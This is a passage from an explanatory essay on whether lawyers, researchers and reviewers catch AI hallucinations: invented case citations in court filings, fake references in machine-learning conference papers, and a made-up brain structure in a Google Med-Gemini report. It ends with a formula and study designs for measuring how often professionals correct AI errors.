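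Most of these filings come from people without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves in the American part of the database as of October 2025. A year later, Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI tools, counted 1,492 American cases, 587 of which named a lawyer. The lawyers' share stayed at about 40% while the total grew more than fivefold.

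The categories in Charlotin's database are rough. It lists Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, as representing himself, although a licensed lawyer put the fake citations in a court filing. Cohen had found the three fake cases with Google's Bard chatbot and passed them to that lawyer. Cohen and his lawyers had misunderstood who was supposed to check them. Another of his lawyers then discovered that the cases were fake and told the court.

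Finding out that a case doesn't exist takes no legal expertise. Anyone can search court records for it, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. In the Australian case *In re Dayal*, a lawyer gave the court a list of authorities from an AI module in his firm's software. According to Charlotin's summary, neither the lawyer nor anyone else qualified at the firm had checked the list. That failure to check is automation bias in its weak form, so the case shows little about whether the lawyer could have recognised bad law.

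A misrepresented case is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read the decision. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, an American appeals court threw out an appeal whose opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and misrepresented about a dozen real ones. The court did not investigate whether AI was responsible, but noted that the mistakes fitted the usual pattern of AI errors. Some of the real cases had nothing to do with the claims they were cited to support, so a quick reading would have exposed the problem, but it might take a specialist to notice a subtler distortion.

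Even a lawyer who notices a problem may not fix it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. The edit suggests that the lawyer knew something was wrong with the quotations, but not that anyone had read the cited decisions to check what they held.

The number of court filings with invented material fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. If he is right, the decline doesn't show that lawyers have become better at catching errors. They could even be checking less, as recruiters with more accurate AI seemed to do.

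### Invented references at AI conferences

Authors and reviewers at AI conferences know both the subject of the papers and the technology that produces fake references. Even so, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report 100 fake references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. The researchers work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used.

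That software flags any reference it can't find online. A person then checks each one and sets aside misspellings, dead links and other errors that a human could plausibly have made. Some doubt remains about how a bad reference came about. One team replied that a mistake had occurred in generating a reference, and supplied the real paper they had meant to cite.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for fake citations in all the papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers in which a cited title matched nothing in the databases. They then looked for each cited work by hand, and counted a reference as fake only if they could not find the work or if at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source. They confirmed a fake in only 295 papers. Many of the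 false alarms occurred because the software misread the reference list.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people checked over about a month.

| Analysis | Papers examined | Papers with a confirmed bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 51 (1.1%) |
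| Sakai and colleagues, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020–2024 average | – | 0.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | – | 1.6% |

The analyses define a bad reference differently, so the rows do not rank the conferences. Xu and colleagues count wrong titles that people copied from one another, including one that appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it. They found a rate close to 1% even before ChatGPT existed, so a bad reference does not prove that anyone used AI. The increase in 2025 is better evidence of AI's effect than the total is.

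Conference organisers have since run their own checks. ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, compared the references in submissions with bibliographic databases and the web. Its software produced many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper, and authors could appeal against a rejection. After software flagged references and experts confirmed that they were fake, the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, rejected over 100 papers that they had already accepted.

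ACL's reviewers had already caught fake references in many other submissions, which the organisers also rejected. A count of accepted papers with fake references leaves out the cases that reviewers caught.

Some of the fake references in NeurIPS papers needed no expertise to spot. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another began "Firstname Lastname". Knowledge of the field would have helped readers spot others, such as one that credited Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who are famous for a method of training neural networks, with a paper on predicting clicks. Sakai and colleagues think only readers who know the cited work well are likely to notice a typical fake among genuine references.

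Knowing the field could also make a fake citation more convincing, because a specialist might find prominent names reassuring. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives the example of a citation with a real title but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field.

Searching for the title will usually expose a fake citation, whether or not it looks suspicious. The search has to reach the paper itself, because Google Scholar sometimes lists papers that don't exist. Sakai and colleagues found that more than one published paper had cited one of these nonexistent papers.

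In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers said they pasted in reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 who used AI said they cited papers it suggested without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. Fake references are mostly evidence that specialists skip a simple check, so they don't show how well those specialists judge the argument of a paper they have read.

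### A brain structure that does not exist

In May 2024, Google published a brain-scan report by its medical AI system, Med-Gemini, that mentioned the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The phrase combines the names of the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery, which carries blood to the brainstem. It appeared in both a blog post and a research paper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*.

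Tangermann writes in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that more than a year passed before anyone caught the error. The neurologist Bryan Moore then reported it to Google. According to the AI Incident Database, Google changed the blog post to "basal ganglia" without announcing the correction, left the paper unchanged, and told Moore that the mistake was a typo. After he publicly criticised the silent edit, Google restored the original phrase and added an explanation.

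In the caption to the scan in Corrado and Barral (2024), *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Google describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the system had learned from its training data, and maintains that the report's meaning is unchanged.

Unlike with a fake citation, a reader needs some knowledge of anatomy to suspect this error, but can then confirm it with a medical dictionary. Someone probably did read the passage. According to the caption, Med-Gemini's report includes a finding that the original radiologist had missed, so someone had evidently compared the two reports.

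If Google is right that the slip is common, experts may have understood what was meant and read on, as people do with a misspelling. Familiarity with such reports could then make the error harder to notice. This is only a guess, because the public record doesn't show which authors read the passage or how many of them knew neuroanatomy. It also doesn't show how much the error mattered. A reader who understands "basal" won't be misled, but one who thinks of the basilar artery could look for a problem in the wrong part of the brain.

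### Whether seniority helped

Court records rarely make it possible to compare junior and senior lawyers, so the nearest substitute is firm size. Of the 129 firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. But small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and a lawyer working alone may have 30 years' experience. Such lawyers may also miss errors because nobody else checks their work, rather than because they know less law.

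Senior professionals can let AI errors through too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of AI errors in a top law firm's filing and of a Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean over AI-generated references.

Researchers checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and measured how much the share they could not trace had risen since before LLMs. They then compared researchers whose papers were likely to contain AI-invented references with those who wrote other papers in the same field at the same time. On the preprint site arXiv, the last-named authors on the suspect papers, who in many fields are the senior ones, had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than their counterparts on the other papers. In a sample of journal articles, the difference was 27%.

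Experienced researchers may recognise more invented references because they know the literature. They may also ask AI for references less often, or have more co-authors to check the list. Papers with larger teams did have fewer invented references. The comparison between junior and senior researchers does not hold AI use constant, so it can't separate these explanations. A study could test recognition directly by giving both groups the same AI-written reference lists and comparing which invented references each group removes.

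### What a count of failures leaves out

Four unknown quantities determine how many failures end up in a record such as Charlotin's:

Recorded failures = D × e × (1 − c) × r

Here D is the number of documents that professionals draft with AI, and e is the share of those drafts that contain an AI error. Professionals correct a share c of the faulty drafts, and someone later finds and records a share r of the remaining ones. Only c measures how well professionals protect against the AI's errors.

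Professionals could catch very different shares of AI errors and still have the same number of recorded failures. Suppose lawyers receive 100,000 AI drafts that cite invented cases and correct 99% of them. If judges expose half of the remaining 1,000, there will be 500 recorded failures. There will also be 500 if lawyers receive only 1,000 such drafts and correct none, and judges again expose half.

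The conference analyses avoid part of this problem because they covered whole sets of papers, including ones nobody had complained about, so they give a rate of bad references per paper. They still can't give c, because nobody knows how many authors used AI to find references or how many fakes those authors deleted before submitting.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring a true failure rate, but for journals rather than authors. They took 2,241 biology preprints that had suspect references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. Editors, reviewers and authors together had removed only about 15%. That is a poor result for the publishing process, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer who looked up a fake reference would have failed to recognise it.

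Researchers could start by checking every citation in a random sample of lawyers' court filings. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of 2,000 would include about 20 such filings, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Researchers could then compare lawyers by years in practice, though a reliable comparison would need a much larger sample.

To estimate c, researchers would also need the AI-assisted drafts as professionals first receive them. A law firm or journal could save a random sample of these drafts and have independent checkers find the errors. Comparing the drafts with the final versions would show what share of the errors each professional removed. A log of which sources they opened would help distinguish those who never checked the sources from those who checked and were still misled. The comparison should also count the sound citations that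 professionals deleted, because a lawyer who deletes every unfamiliar case will avoid filing fake ones but may lose good arguments.
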